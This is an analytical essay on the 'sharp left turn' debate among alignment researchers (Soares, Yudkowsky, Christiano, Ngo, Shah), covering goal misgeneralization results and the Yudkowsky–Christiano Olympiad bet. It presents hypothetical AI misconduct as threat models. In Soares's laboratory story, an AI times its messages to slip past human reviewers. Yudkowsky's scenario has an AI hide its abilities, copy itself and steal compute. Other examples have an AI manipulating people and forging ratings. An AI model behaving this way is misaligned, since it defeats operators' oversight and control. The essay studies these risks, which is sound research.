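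Krakovna and her colleagues had promised to deal with alignment failure in a later post, which appeared in November 2022 and mostly described a plan. Developers would look for a model with good goals before the turn, starting again whenever they found bad goals or signs of deception. The model would then protect its own goals through the turn. The search might fail because deceptive models could greatly outnumber aligned ones, or because training could favour them. But Krakovna and her colleagues conceded that such arguments show only that the search would be difficult, and don't provide a mechanism by which it would fail. They came closer to a mechanism when they discussed the turn itself. A model might not foresee how a change in its thinking would affect its goals, or might not yet understand what people want well enough to preserve the right goals.

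The first commenter thought this still missed the main problem. A system could keep the same goals and still stop doing what people wanted, because what they wanted had never been the best way to achieve those goals. For instance, a system that aims at high customer ratings will give good service while that is the only way to get them, and forge the ratings once it can. Krakovna replied that she counted this as part of preserving goals, and agreed that it was a serious challenge for the plan. She expected that a model that really wanted to help people would ask them for guidance when its understanding of the world changed. That may be right, but it assumes that developers have already found such a model.

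### Soares's worked example

Soares gives a much more detailed account in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He imagines an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. The AI's developers have trained it against deception, and it now has internal mechanisms that detect deceptive thoughts as they begin and shut them down.

The AI prepares an unusually long batch of instructions. It simplifies the plan to look for flaws, a habit that has recently been useful, and notices that longer messages have led to disproportionately longer delays. It calculates that this batch has a more than 1% chance of locking up the laboratory for 200 years. The delays actually happen because the operators read long messages before approving them. The AI can't work this out because its training blocks it from thinking about how to get past the operators.

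The AI's reasoning keeps stalling, so a monitoring process tries another technique that has worked before, which is to translate the problem into an abstract form and solve it there. The problem becomes a network of points and connections, some of which represent the operators and how carefully they check. The mechanisms that block deception have never been applied to networks like this, and they don't react. The AI soon finds that it should send a dozen or so much smaller requests, wait for a particular weekday, and then send the long one. This plan would slip its instructions past the people whose job is to check them, although none of the techniques it used to find the plan was deceptive in itself.

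This answers the objection, at least for one safety method. The AI learns general techniques on harmless problems, gets better at combining them, and only later uses them to get around the block. Training doesn't prevent this because the combination never came up in training, and because developers can't penalize looking at a problem from another angle without severely limiting what the AI can do. The story doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability either. Gradient descent can build each technique in small steps, and the first deceptive use can still come without warning.

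The AI doesn't need a sinister goal either, since its only goal is to keep the laboratory working. Soares's deeper claim is that deceiving the operators really would help the AI do this, and that a system good at exploiting useful facts will tend to exploit this one.

Soares wrote the story for researchers who hoped to make AI honest by penalizing deception. He says in a footnote that it isn't a reply to methods that train an AI to report its own thoughts faithfully. He expects a similar problem there, but doesn't work out an example. Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would get around the penalties by translating its problem into a network instead of doing something far more mundane. Soares called this a fine question. The question matters because a mundane workaround would probably appear early, in a weak system, where developers could notice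 and learn from it. The danger in the story comes from a workaround that becomes available only once the AI is very capable.

Soares himself calls the story unlikely and overly specific. But he warns readers not to take comfort from this, because an AI that organized its thoughts differently would have "some other vulnerability".

### The mechanism-agnostic reply

With this remark Soares switches to a mechanism-agnostic argument, meaning he argues that an outcome is likely by many routes without saying which one will occur. Similarly, a bridge inspector who finds every beam rusted through can predict a collapse without knowing which beam will break first.

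Yudkowsky had already defended this way of arguing in September 2021, when he debated the speed of takeoff with Christiano. Christiano had argued in an earlier essay that a slightly worse AI would probably come before an incredibly intelligent one, and would already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky responded with a story in which a company sets its AI to improve itself, likes the result, and gives it ten times the computing power. The next version is general enough to realize that it should hide its abilities. It builds a copy of itself elsewhere on the internet, steals more computing power, and becomes superintelligent. Most of the technology existed one step earlier, but it had hardly affected the world.

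Yudkowsky complains that people treat a story like this as the foundation of his whole view and think that the smallest departure from it refutes him. He says he is "simply exhibiting non-ruled-out models" in which Christiano's premise holds but his conclusion does not.

He is right as a point of logic. If someone argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have had 95% of the impact, one possible exception shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. The exception needn't be likely, and ruling it out doesn't rule out the others. Similarly, a critic who showed that no AI would ever think like the one in Soares's laboratory wouldn't have shown that training against deception is safe.

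But a possible story establishes only that the probability of failure isn't zero, and proponents claim that failure is likely. If the routes don't overlap, the total probability is a sum over all of them:

P(failure) = P(route 1) × P(failure on route 1) + P(route 2) × P(failure on route 2) + …

If the laboratory story describes one route in a thousand, it can't add more than 0.1% to the total, however convincing it is. Nine more stories like it would bring the total to 1% at most. To reach 90%, proponents need a reason to think that alignment also fails on most of the routes that nobody has described.

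A large number of weak points could provide this reason, but only if a capable system's chance of getting through each one is high enough. If a safety method has fifty weak points, and the system has an independent 5% chance of getting through each, the chance that it gets through at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If developers can cut the chance at each point to 0.5%, the total falls to about 22%. The form of the argument gives no reason to prefer one figure over the other. The weak points are also unlikely to be independent. Developers who find one may learn how to fix the others, while a flaw in their basic approach could affect them all.

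Christiano adds that alignment could also succeed by many routes. He thinks Yudkowsky rightly allows that future AI systems may find ways to cause trouble that nobody can name yet, but gives far less credit to future researchers who might find ways to prevent it. In the takeoff debate, Yudkowsky makes a similar complaint about Christiano, accusing him of arguing from ignorance by treating smooth progress as the default when he doesn't know how intelligence works. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to someone who treats failure as the default.

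Proponents have a candidate for the common reason they need. Deceiving its operators may help an AI whatever tools it thinks with, just as almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. This would make deception likely without determining how it comes about. Soares sees two ways to address the problem. Developers could build an AI that wouldn't gain anything by deceiving them, or one that never combines its techniques in a way that leads it to exploit that advantage. He thinks the latter would require a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than most people expect. So the mechanism-agnostic reply depends on the claim that training won't reliably achieve either of these, and the mechanisms for a jump in capabilities do little to support that claim.

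In chess, a prediction of this kind has much better support. Anyone can predict that a novice will lose to a strong engine without being able to name the moves. Under the Elo rating system, which estimates results from the gap between two players' ratings, an engine rated 2,000 points above its opponent is expected to score about 100,000 points for every one the opponent scores. Engines have also demonstrated their superiority in an enormous number of games. It is also clear why the engine wins such different games. It looks for moves that work against every reply it can find, so a novice who avoids one trap usually falls into another.

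Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems going through a sharp left turn. More importantly, everyone knows the chess engine's goal, because its designers built it to win. An argument about alignment has to settle whether a very capable AI would have aims opposed to ours. The chess comparison makes it plausible that such an AI would defeat us by means we couldn't foresee if it were against us, but gives no reason to think that it would be. If the designers had built the same engine to lose, it would nearly always lose to the novice, and nobody could predict those moves either.

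## Whether an informal theory can be held to standards of precision

People who ask for a mechanism assume that a claim about future AI should be precise enough to examine in detail. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo argued about a version of this assumption in late 2021, several months before Soares named the sharp left turn. They were discussing consequentialism, by which Yudkowsky means choosing actions by predicting their consequences. He thinks that any system able to solve hard and unfamiliar problems must do something like this, and that it will treat human attempts to stop it as another obstacle. Soares's attractor argument relies on much the same idea.

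### Ngo's request for predictions

Consequentialism has an exact form called expected utility theory. An agent scores each possible outcome by how much it wants that outcome, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. One argument for the theory is that an agent that breaks its rules can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny to swap a fruit for one they prefer. Starting with an apple, they pay to swap it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, and end up with the fruit they started with and three pence less. Yudkowsky thought working through a few dozen such puzzles might help people see what he meant.

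When Ngo and Yudkowsky debated in September 2021, Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted. He was willing to grant that it was deep, but said that deep theories tend to explain things nobody had in mind at first. He argued that if this one can forecast the behaviour of minds that don't exist yet, it should also have revealed something about the minds we can already study. He added that people often overestimate how strongly the facts they already know support an elegant theory, and that advance predictions are almost the only reliable protection against this.

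Yudkowsky cited the Moon landings by a species that evolved on the savannah, an example Soares later reused. He also said the theory predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it. Ngo objected that everybody already knew these things. Yudkowsky replied that people usually know what such theories predict from common sense. For example, evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which surprises nobody, but if the theory were false, creatures could just as easily have evolved to enjoy rolling down hills. He said he would love to have detailed predictions confirmed by experiment, but implied that this was too much to expect. Because there are only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, natural selection and humans, he thought people who refused to reason from them would end up relying on some other theory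 without admitting it.

Yudkowsky is right that old facts can support a theory, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on whether somebody wrote the prediction down beforehand. But someone who already knows the answer can easily misjudge how probable the theory made it, so advance predictions test the person using the theory as well as the theory itself. Yudkowsky says that any theory will fit the past if a careless person derives the predictions, and Ngo answered that he wanted to check for exactly this.

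### Two kinds of idea

Ngo explained his request more clearly in public comments that November, which Shah and Yudkowsky reprinted with a discussion of their own. He said that Yudkowsky had the abstraction in his head and he did not. When Yudkowsky told him that something followed from consequentialism, it was like hearing the investor George Soros talk about reflexivity, the idea that investors' beliefs about a market change the market, which then changes their beliefs. Ngo objected that such ideas are too poorly defined to support reliable predictions. He would have preferred a full explanation of consequentialism. Without one, an impressive advance prediction would help him tell a "crisp" abstraction from an evocative metaphor, much as asking for a bet helps to tell a forecast from hindsight.

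In another comment, he compared asking how expected utility theory is wrong about AI to asking how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy. Economies resemble fluids in that money flows and there can be turbulence. He admitted that the comparison was exaggerated, since he thought there was something important in consequentialism.

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was conflating two kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity describes how the world happens to be, and people came to trust it because of predictions such as the existence of Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic. Nobody runs an experiment to learn whether 2 + 2 = 4, although people do have to check that they are counting the right things. Yudkowsky imagined someone asking Newton to show that calculus is powerful by using it to make something valuable, as an alchemist might. That person should instead ask how Newton knows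 that the planets follow his equations. Likewise, Yudkowsky thought Ngo should ask how we know that real systems end up close to the abstraction of consequentialism.

This distinction is sound, and it answers part of Ngo's request, since the argument about the fruit needs no experimental support. But that argument shows only what an agent must be like if nobody can exploit it in this way, not how close a trained neural network will come to being such an agent or what goals it will have. Yudkowsky himself forecast in the debate that an AI that solves many new problems will weigh outcomes and probabilities "by default, usually, roughly". Those qualifications allow for many different systems, some of which might accept being switched off.

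Yudkowsky also doesn't say clearly what would count as an exception. Ngo mentioned the human instinct not to kill, which people don't usually think of as a means to anything. Yudkowsky answered that people were failing to notice their own consequentialism, not departing from it. He may be right, since people can plan well without noticing how they do it. But if someone who calculates consequences and someone who refuses to are both consequentialists, it is hard to know what wouldn't count as consequentialism. Ngo replied that nobody has this trouble when applying calculus to planets, because everyone knows exactly what the symbols stand for. He was more worried about cases like cultural evolution, where people apply a good theory's name to something that only partly resembles what the theory describes.

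Ngo never said which prediction would satisfy him. When Yudkowsky asked him, Ngo replied that deep theories shed light in all sorts of unexpected places. A commenter then offered him a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B and B back into A. Doing both at once wastes energy, so the bacterium should suppress one of the reactions. Utility theory extends this to any number of reactions. It predicts that biologists could give each chemical a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction that uses up more value than it produces. If the cell seemed to break this rule, the commenter expected biologists to find that it was doing something useful they hadn't noticed. If they looked and found nothing, that would count heavily against the theory.

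Ngo called this very useful and wanted more examples like it. But if biologists confirmed the prediction, they would show that the abstraction is precise enough to use and that it fits organisms from which natural selection has been removing waste for billions of years. They would learn little about whether it fits a neural network trained for a few months equally well. Ngo's test can show that a supposed theory is only a metaphor, but it can't settle whether a good theory applies to AGI. Yudkowsky was right to call that the proper question, though he had only his two examples to answer it with.

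### Yudkowsky's counter-charge

Yudkowsky thinks the optimists are the vague ones. He told Shah that they keep their plans abstract because the plans look wrong once described in detail. Suppose somebody proposes an AGI that just helps people. Asked how powerful it is, they briefly imagine it handing over the recipes for protein factories that build nanotechnology, and answer that it is powerful enough to save the world. Asked how safe it is, they imagine it giving a mathematician a hint about a theorem, and answer that it is perfectly safe. Each answer is true of some system, but the two answers need not be true of the same one. A hint about a theorem won't save the world, and nobody could check the megabytes of instructions that go to the nanotechnology.

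He also retold a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, who once sat in on a class that was discussing "essential objects". Feynman asked whether a brick was an essential object, and everyone in the room turned out to have a different idea of what that would mean.

Shah accepted that it was reasonable to suspect people of this, but said he found stories of disaster just as short on detail. He had no trouble with the part where an AI designs a pathogen, but the stories didn't explain how people had built the superintelligence or why it was misaligned enough to kill everyone. He then described some tasks that safe AI assistants could do. They could examine another network and give its components names that people understand, rewrite the network as a readable computer program, or search for inputs that would make it behave badly.

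Yudkowsky thought these were more of the clever ideas that researchers already had for understanding networks. He expected better tools to show people that their AI was planning to kill them, but not how to build one that wasn't. Shah agreed that it was worth distinguishing his modest assistants from an AI that produces a complete solution. They still disagreed after making that distinction, and Shah concluded that vagueness about what the assistants would do did not cause the dispute.

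Yudkowsky also described a specific way that disaster could happen. He asked Shah to imagine a scaled-up version of something like MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned to play games without being told the rules. Its developers train it on video games, puzzles, robot tasks and a huge amount of text. It gets better at planning and learns about the people who wrote the text. Eventually it realizes that people affect whether it succeeds at its tasks, so it begins to manipulate them, just as it once planned around enemies in Super Mario. Its developers recognize the warning sign but can't fix the cause, while building a similar system gets easier for others. Shah thought such manipulation would happen eventually, though perhaps less quickly than Yudkowsky expected.

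They disagreed about what training could do about it. Shah suggested letting an AI reply to emails and posts while people rated its answers, and doing the same in a wide range of other situations. Yudkowsky objected that any task powerful enough to save the world would be extremely far from those situations. Shah accepted this, but thought it gave no strong reason to expect either success or failure. Yudkowsky then said that he expected "the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail", where corrigibility means accepting correction and shutdown. This is the central claim of the sharp left turn, which was named seven months later. Shah said he wasn't clear why Yudkowsky expected it so strongly. Yudkowsky referred him to earlier explanations and to MIRI's failed attempts to find a form of corrigibility compatible with coherent planning.

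The counter-charge is a good objection to anyone who does what the person in Yudkowsky's example does, but it doesn't apply to Shah, who named his assistants' tasks and didn't claim they would be enough. It doesn't answer Ngo either, because pointing out that a safety plan is vague doesn't make the argument for danger any clearer. The MuZero story is a better reply, since it shows that Yudkowsky can describe how an AI might become dangerous. But he is concrete about how the AI acquires its abilities and much less specific about why its good behaviour would fail to spread, which is where Shah wanted more detail.

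### What a vague threat model is good for

Ideas often come before their definitions. People could tell hot water from cold for thousands of years before anyone built a thermometer, and nobody could have built one without some idea of temperature. An early definition can also capture the wrong thing, as happened when Perez and Nanda made the sharp left turn measurable by leaving out alignment. A commenter who disagreed with Christiano argued that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem may itself be the hard part. If so, researchers who work only on what they can already describe may never reach it. The commenter compared ignoring evidence until somebody formalizes it to saying we have no idea whether an updated vaccine works until a full clinical trial has finished.

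A threat model may not need much precision if its only purpose is to direct attention. A farmer who hears that a drought is likely has good reason to think about water, even if nobody can say when it will start. *Threat Model Literature Review* (November 2022) credits the sharp left turn with being useful in this way, since it might remind researchers that an alignment technique has to keep working at a high level of capability. The review also criticizes Soares for relying heavily on an analogy with human intelligence and saying little directly about why capabilities would generalize further than alignment.

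But the farmer can't use the warning to choose between digging a well and building a tank, because that choice depends on how long the drought will last and whether it will dry up the groundwater. Soares made choices of this sort in his July 2022 post, when he used the sharp left turn to judge other people's research. Christiano commented on the post that he doubted Soares's intuition about the hard part of alignment was precise enough to guide research priorities, because it had had so little contact with reality or formal reasoning. Christiano had spent a lot of time around MIRI and suspected that he understood its views better than almost anyone outside it, so his doubt is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with them.

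He recommended starting with the hardest difficulties that researchers can describe concretely. At the Alignment Research Center, which he led, he and his colleagues wrote down specific ways an AI's abilities might carry over to new situations. For example, it might have an accurate model of cause and effect, reason through longer chains of logic, or keep learning by trial and error after its release. They then asked whether a proposed safety method would carry over as well. If it wouldn't, they added the gap to their list of problems, and they worked on the gaps that known techniques seemed least able to close.

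Christiano used "concrete" to mean that people should give examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular approaches, say where in a plan it will appear, and change their minds if it doesn't. He didn't mean that they had to use mathematics. He thought the sharp left turn had no such examples behind it, because existing plans failed for more basic reasons that people could already describe. He compared this to a cryptographer trying to stop eavesdroppers from secretly relaying messages between two people. A sceptic tells the cryptographer to stop fiddling because the real problem is that security is hard, which is true but doesn't tell the cryptographer what to do.

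This approach could miss a danger that nobody can yet describe. Christiano admitted that it would be in trouble if there were a good argument that plans will fail but no way to tell a concrete story about how. He hadn't found any such argument persuasive, but said he was keen to hear one. His standard is reasonable for a field at this stage, and Soares largely met it for one safety method the following year with his story about the AI that sends instructions to a laboratory.

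Dividing a threat model in two can also show what it supports. Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, separates a development model, which describes how people will build AGI, from a risk model, which describes how AGI then causes a catastrophe. The traditional story about an AI that relentlessly maximizes some quantity has only a risk model, so researchers can look for remedies, such as systems that maximize less, but can't say how likely such an AI is. A forecast that AGI will come from larger language models has only a development model, so researchers can judge how likely it is but can't learn from it what to prevent.

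Shah adds that both halves must use the same notion of AGI. Yudkowsky similarly insists that "powerful" and "safe" should describe the same system. Shah's own threat model joins the halves by supposing that networks trained on many tasks develop general skills, and that when the world then changes, they adapt capably but no longer do what people want. He still thought nobody had a compelling example of a complete threat model.

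On this test, Soares has a risk model but only a sketch of a development model, since he says little about how anyone will build the system he describes. That makes it hard to judge how likely the danger is, and therefore how much other research to give up in order to work on it. Other threat models have the same weakness. *Threat Model Literature Review* criticizes a well-known report on power-seeking AI for lacking a development model. It also notes that Shah's later threat model is harder to evaluate because it deliberately leaves out how developers train the AI.

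### What exact definitions leave out

The closest thing to a formal version of the sharp left turn is the study of goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) uses this term for an agent that keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. One example is an agent that skilfully keeps collecting keys when there are too few boxes left to open with them. Ngo's own threat model, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), relies on the same distinction between losing an ability and using it for the wrong goal, which he described as informal.

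In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried to make the idea more exact. The four people who had broken the sharp left turn into separate claims were all co-authors. They define a model as capable of a task if it can be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs well on that goal without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of what its developers intended but its behaviour is consistent only with a different goal.

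In one of their examples, the researchers showed a large language model called Gopher ten worked problems in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown letters and then did the sum. When they later gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one question before answering. In another experiment, an agent in a simple game learned to pick up shields while monsters were around, and kept collecting them after the monsters had gone. It had trained on games of 25 steps, which gave it little experience of a world without monsters. Agents trained on games of 100 steps didn't make the mistake.

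The definition let Shah and colleagues test a remedy, which nobody could do with Soares's original claim. But it also covers a model that asks what 6 is, which doesn't amount to a sharp left turn. The definition doesn't require a leap in ability, a dangerous level of power, resistance to shutdown, or even a goal inside the model. Shah and colleagues also call their account of capability provisional, and say their approach can't predict whether training will produce the intended goal or another one.

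More recent work has proved theorems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that a system can pursue a substitute goal throughout training and still pass, if the substitute and the intended goal call for different behaviour in few enough training situations. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the two goals call for different behaviour in 1% of situations, and developers accept any system whose average score is within 0.02 of the best possible. A system that pursues the substitute and scores 0 in those situations lowers its average by at most 0.01, so the developers accept it.

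*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about how to get an AI to report what it knows, the problem that divided Soares and Christiano. For example, developers might train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts. The AI might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would say. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, both policies score perfectly. They differ only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

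Behind this lies a more general result. Let U be the objective that developers train on and V some other goal. If the same behaviour is best for both throughout training, but what is best for V elsewhere is very bad for U, then

training that may produce any agent that does best by U in training may produce one that pursues V elsewhere.

So no training method that looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even with perfect feedback. If the engineer's verdicts contain mistakes that follow a learnable pattern, the result is worse, because every fully capable AI will then learn to imitate the engineer.

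The theorem gives a precise form to Soares's point that training has nothing to correct when a bad goal produces good behaviour. But Friedl and colleagues had to leave out much of the dispute. They assume that agents act optimally however their environment changes, so they take for granted that capabilities will generalize. They also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which sets aside Soares's fear that the AI's concepts will become unreadable.

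According to the theorem, training "may" produce the wrong agent, which would be true even if it happened once in a million attempts. How often it happens depends on inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Shah and colleagues say they can't predict its effects, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* doesn't model it, and Friedl and colleagues assume a method that is indifferent between equally capable agents. In 2021 Shah had granted that nothing guaranteed success outside training, but he doubted that failure was likely. The theorems don't address how likely it is.

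### When vagueness does harm

Vagueness does harm when the right decision depends on which meaning people give the claim. To check whether it does, someone can write down two or three precise versions that the wording allows and work out which decision each would support. If they all support the same decision, nobody needs to choose between the versions yet.

Every version of the sharp left turn supports studying how to make alignment carry over to more capable systems, so vagueness doesn't weaken that recommendation. It matters a great deal to Soares's worry that an AI's concepts might rapidly become unreadable to a second network. Anyone who wants to drop research on reading concepts this way because of that worry has to say whether they expect the change to take months or a single night. Optimists who say that AI will help with alignment research also have to specify what kind of system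 they mean, since it may be right to rely on one that only suggests proofs and reckless to rely on one that designs nanotechnology.

Someone who makes a vague claim may not notice that it allows several versions, because they fill in the gaps themselves. A test like Feynman's question about the brick can reveal these differences. Two people who both accept the claim can take the same research plan and separately write down whether it would fail, at what point and why. Soares offered to exchange lists of training methods with his critics, and those lists would have suited this test. If another believer in the sharp left turn had gone through them without seeing his answers and rejected the same methods for the same reasons, Ngo would have had some evidence of a crisp abstraction before any superintelligence existed. If their reasons had differed, Soares would have known which parts of his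 argument to make more precise.

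## Attempts to settle the dispute with bets and near-term predictions

In late 2021, while Ngo was asking Yudkowsky for advance predictions, Christiano asked him to bet. Yudkowsky had written that anyone taken in by Christiano's essay on takeoff was the sort of person who gets "caught flatfooted" by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, and by the language model GPT-3. Christiano replied that if this was true, their expectations must differ, and Yudkowsky should be able to say where. He offered to bet on any topic Yudkowsky picked in AI, science or technology. After many hours of discussion, they agreed on one bet, about a mathematics competition.

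### A test for takeoff speed

Christiano's essay had already proposed a test, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff by this test would mean faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the essay in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted the test on the condition that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days would count as the first one-year doubling. He was then willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before it. He expected growth to stay at around 5% a year, which doubles output in about 14 years, until everybody suddenly died.

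His reasons have as much to do with institutions as with AI. He said that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time. He expected regulators to hold back most of what useful AI could do until some AI was capable enough to get around them. Someone who expects AI to improve smoothly could therefore agree with Yudkowsky about output, if they also expect businesses and governments to adopt it slowly. The test measures how AI affects the economy, which is only loosely connected to whether its abilities jump.

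It also makes an awkward bet, because nobody would be left to pay Yudkowsky if he were right, while Christiano could collect after four years of extraordinary growth. Christiano was willing to concede a little early, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before, but he admitted that it was unsatisfying to wait until just before the end.

### Why the near future didn't separate them

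Christiano suggested many other quantities, including scores on standard AI tests in one, two and five years, the cost of training the largest models, investment in AI, the value of AI companies, and progress in translation and robotics. He planned to forecast most of them by extending existing trends, and thought Yudkowsky would overestimate how often trends break.

Yudkowsky wouldn't give figures, telling Christiano, "I don't think I know numbers." Christiano complained that they never got far enough to compare forecasts and find that they matched, because Yudkowsky didn't offer probability distributions over measurable quantities, such as a 30% chance of a score above 80 and a 10% chance of one above 90.

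Yudkowsky saw little to bet on, because he thought both men would forecast the next few years by extending the same trend lines. As he described the disagreement, he expected business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, while Christiano expected smooth growth to continue until it ends the world smoothly. Some proposed bets failed because the two men made the same prediction. For example, neither expected an AI to pass a rigorous Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a human, until very late.

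In a later conversation with Yudkowsky and Christiano, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a bet on a group of trends. Yudkowsky could predict that more than a certain number would rise above their expected path within two or three years, without having to say which. He liked the idea but doubted that he and Christiano would agree on terms. He imagined pointing out that AI was taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would then bet on that trend continuing, and Yudkowsky would object that it was his trend. Each thought the present world already fitted his own model, so neither felt obliged to make a bold prediction.

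The basket was still the best idea they had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Christiano gives each of 40 trends a 5% chance of breaking upwards and Yudkowsky gives each a 15% chance. Christiano then expects two breaks and Yudkowsky expects six. If six trends break, the likelihood ratio is

(0.15 / 0.05)⁶ × (0.85 / 0.95)³⁴ ≈ 17

in Yudkowsky's favour. If only two break, it is between 7 and 8 in Christiano's. The calculation assumes that the breaks are independent, although one invention could cause several of them. But it shows that someone who finds the future hard to predict can still make a testable forecast, because they should expect more surprises than someone who finds it orderly.

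Yudkowsky admitted that he could not have predicted in 2015 that computer Go would break its trend. As he remembered it, skilled forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol, and he hadn't disagreed. He was criticizing other people for missing something he had missed too. That can be fair, since someone who gives surprises a modest chance will forecast better than someone who gives them almost none. But to earn credit for this, he would have had to say how large a chance he gave.

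Yudkowsky and Christiano named a few signs that would favour one view over the other. Yudkowsky said that if Tesla was preparing to build a factory that could copy itself, including the mines and chips, the world would clearly be the one Christiano expected. He guessed that $10 trillion of spending on a single AGI project might be 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. Christiano said that AI which looked very smart but added little economic value would favour Yudkowsky's view. They also disagreed mildly about romantic chatbots. Christiano would have been fairly surprised if these earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, whereas Yudkowsky leaned towards the chatbots reaching their figure first.

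All these signs are about money and the pace of progress. Yudkowsky and Christiano may have been closer on alignment than their argument suggests. Yudkowsky predicted that near the end the state of alignment would be so awful that even Christiano would be dismayed. Christiano gave this perhaps a 50% chance, but he didn't expect a fast takeoff to be the reason.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly six-problem contest for school students. In November 2021, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky thought this was too low and said at least 16%. Christiano, who had competed in 2008, started below 4%. He then went through the problems from ten recent contests and saw that in some years an AI could win gold without solving the hardest ones. He raised his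 estimate to 8%, but kept 4% for an AI solving the single hardest problem.

Christiano published the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He measured the stakes in bits. The number of bits is the base-two logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so one bit doubles the odds. Bits from independent predictions add up.

| Result | Yudkowsky's probability | Christiano's probability | Ratio | Credit |
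|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 16% | 8% | 16 / 8 = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 84% | 92% | 92 / 84 ≈ 1.10 | about 1/8 bit to Christiano |

The stakes are uneven because a gold was unlikely on either view. An observer who trusted both men equally and treated the bet as a fair test of Yudkowsky's whole outlook would favour him by two to one after a gold. Christiano originally wrote something like this, but a commenter thought the update far too strong for a question that neither man had studied much, and suggested a factor of about 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved the passage to a footnote.

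Even taken at face value, the bet could be expected to provide little evidence about who was right. If Yudkowsky's 16% was correct, the result would favor him by about 0.05 bits on average (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). If Christiano's 8% was correct, it would favor him by about 0.04 bits. At those rates, establishing odds of ten to one between them would take roughly seventy or eighty independent bets of this kind.

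Christiano said in advance that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. He called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about deep facts of intelligence, or about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. He also thought it would reveal little about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

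MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* described the bet more simply, as reflecting the two men's different views on how continuous and predictable AI progress is. Given Christiano's caveats, that description overstates how well the bet reflected those views, though the caveats fit awkwardly with his promise to move 20 points towards a hard takeoff. He seems to have thought that a gold medal would show how far a burst of engineering effort can take a neglected field, and that AI as a whole might then advance in the same way.

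Many people also agreed with Yudkowsky about the Olympiad without sharing his theory, so a correct prediction would do little to support it. One commenter took his side of the bet for different reasons, and believed that most people in deep learning would put the probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position.

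### What the gold medal showed

OpenAI announced in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the announcement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, three former medallists graded each proof independently and agreed on a total of 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Google published its result two days later. Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model had earned the same score on the same five problems.

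Even this carefully worded bet was ambiguous. Yudkowsky had at one point spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before the contest took place. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, Christiano said he hoped to settle both the bet and the market on the second version, which was more precise. The market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, and Yudkowsky won his bit.

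Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so their golds did not count against his separate 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky never gave his own probability for that question. Christiano had said beforehand that a gold without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as solving it would, but by less.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that bad luck with the problems made the result uninformative. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of each problem. The contest usually has two hard ones, but in 2025 the five that the models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. That May, a Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national contest, so the five solutions showed nothing new about how hard a problem AI could solve. The failure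 on the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Epoch AI saw an advance in reliability, however, because each model had one attempt and produced five proofs without a logical gap.

But Epoch AI was comparing the result with what people knew in the spring of 2025. The bet was based on what two people expected in 2021, and by that standard the result was a large surprise. One of the OpenAI researchers recalled that in 2021 his doctoral adviser had asked him to forecast progress by July 2025. He predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic, but AI went on to win gold at the Olympiad.

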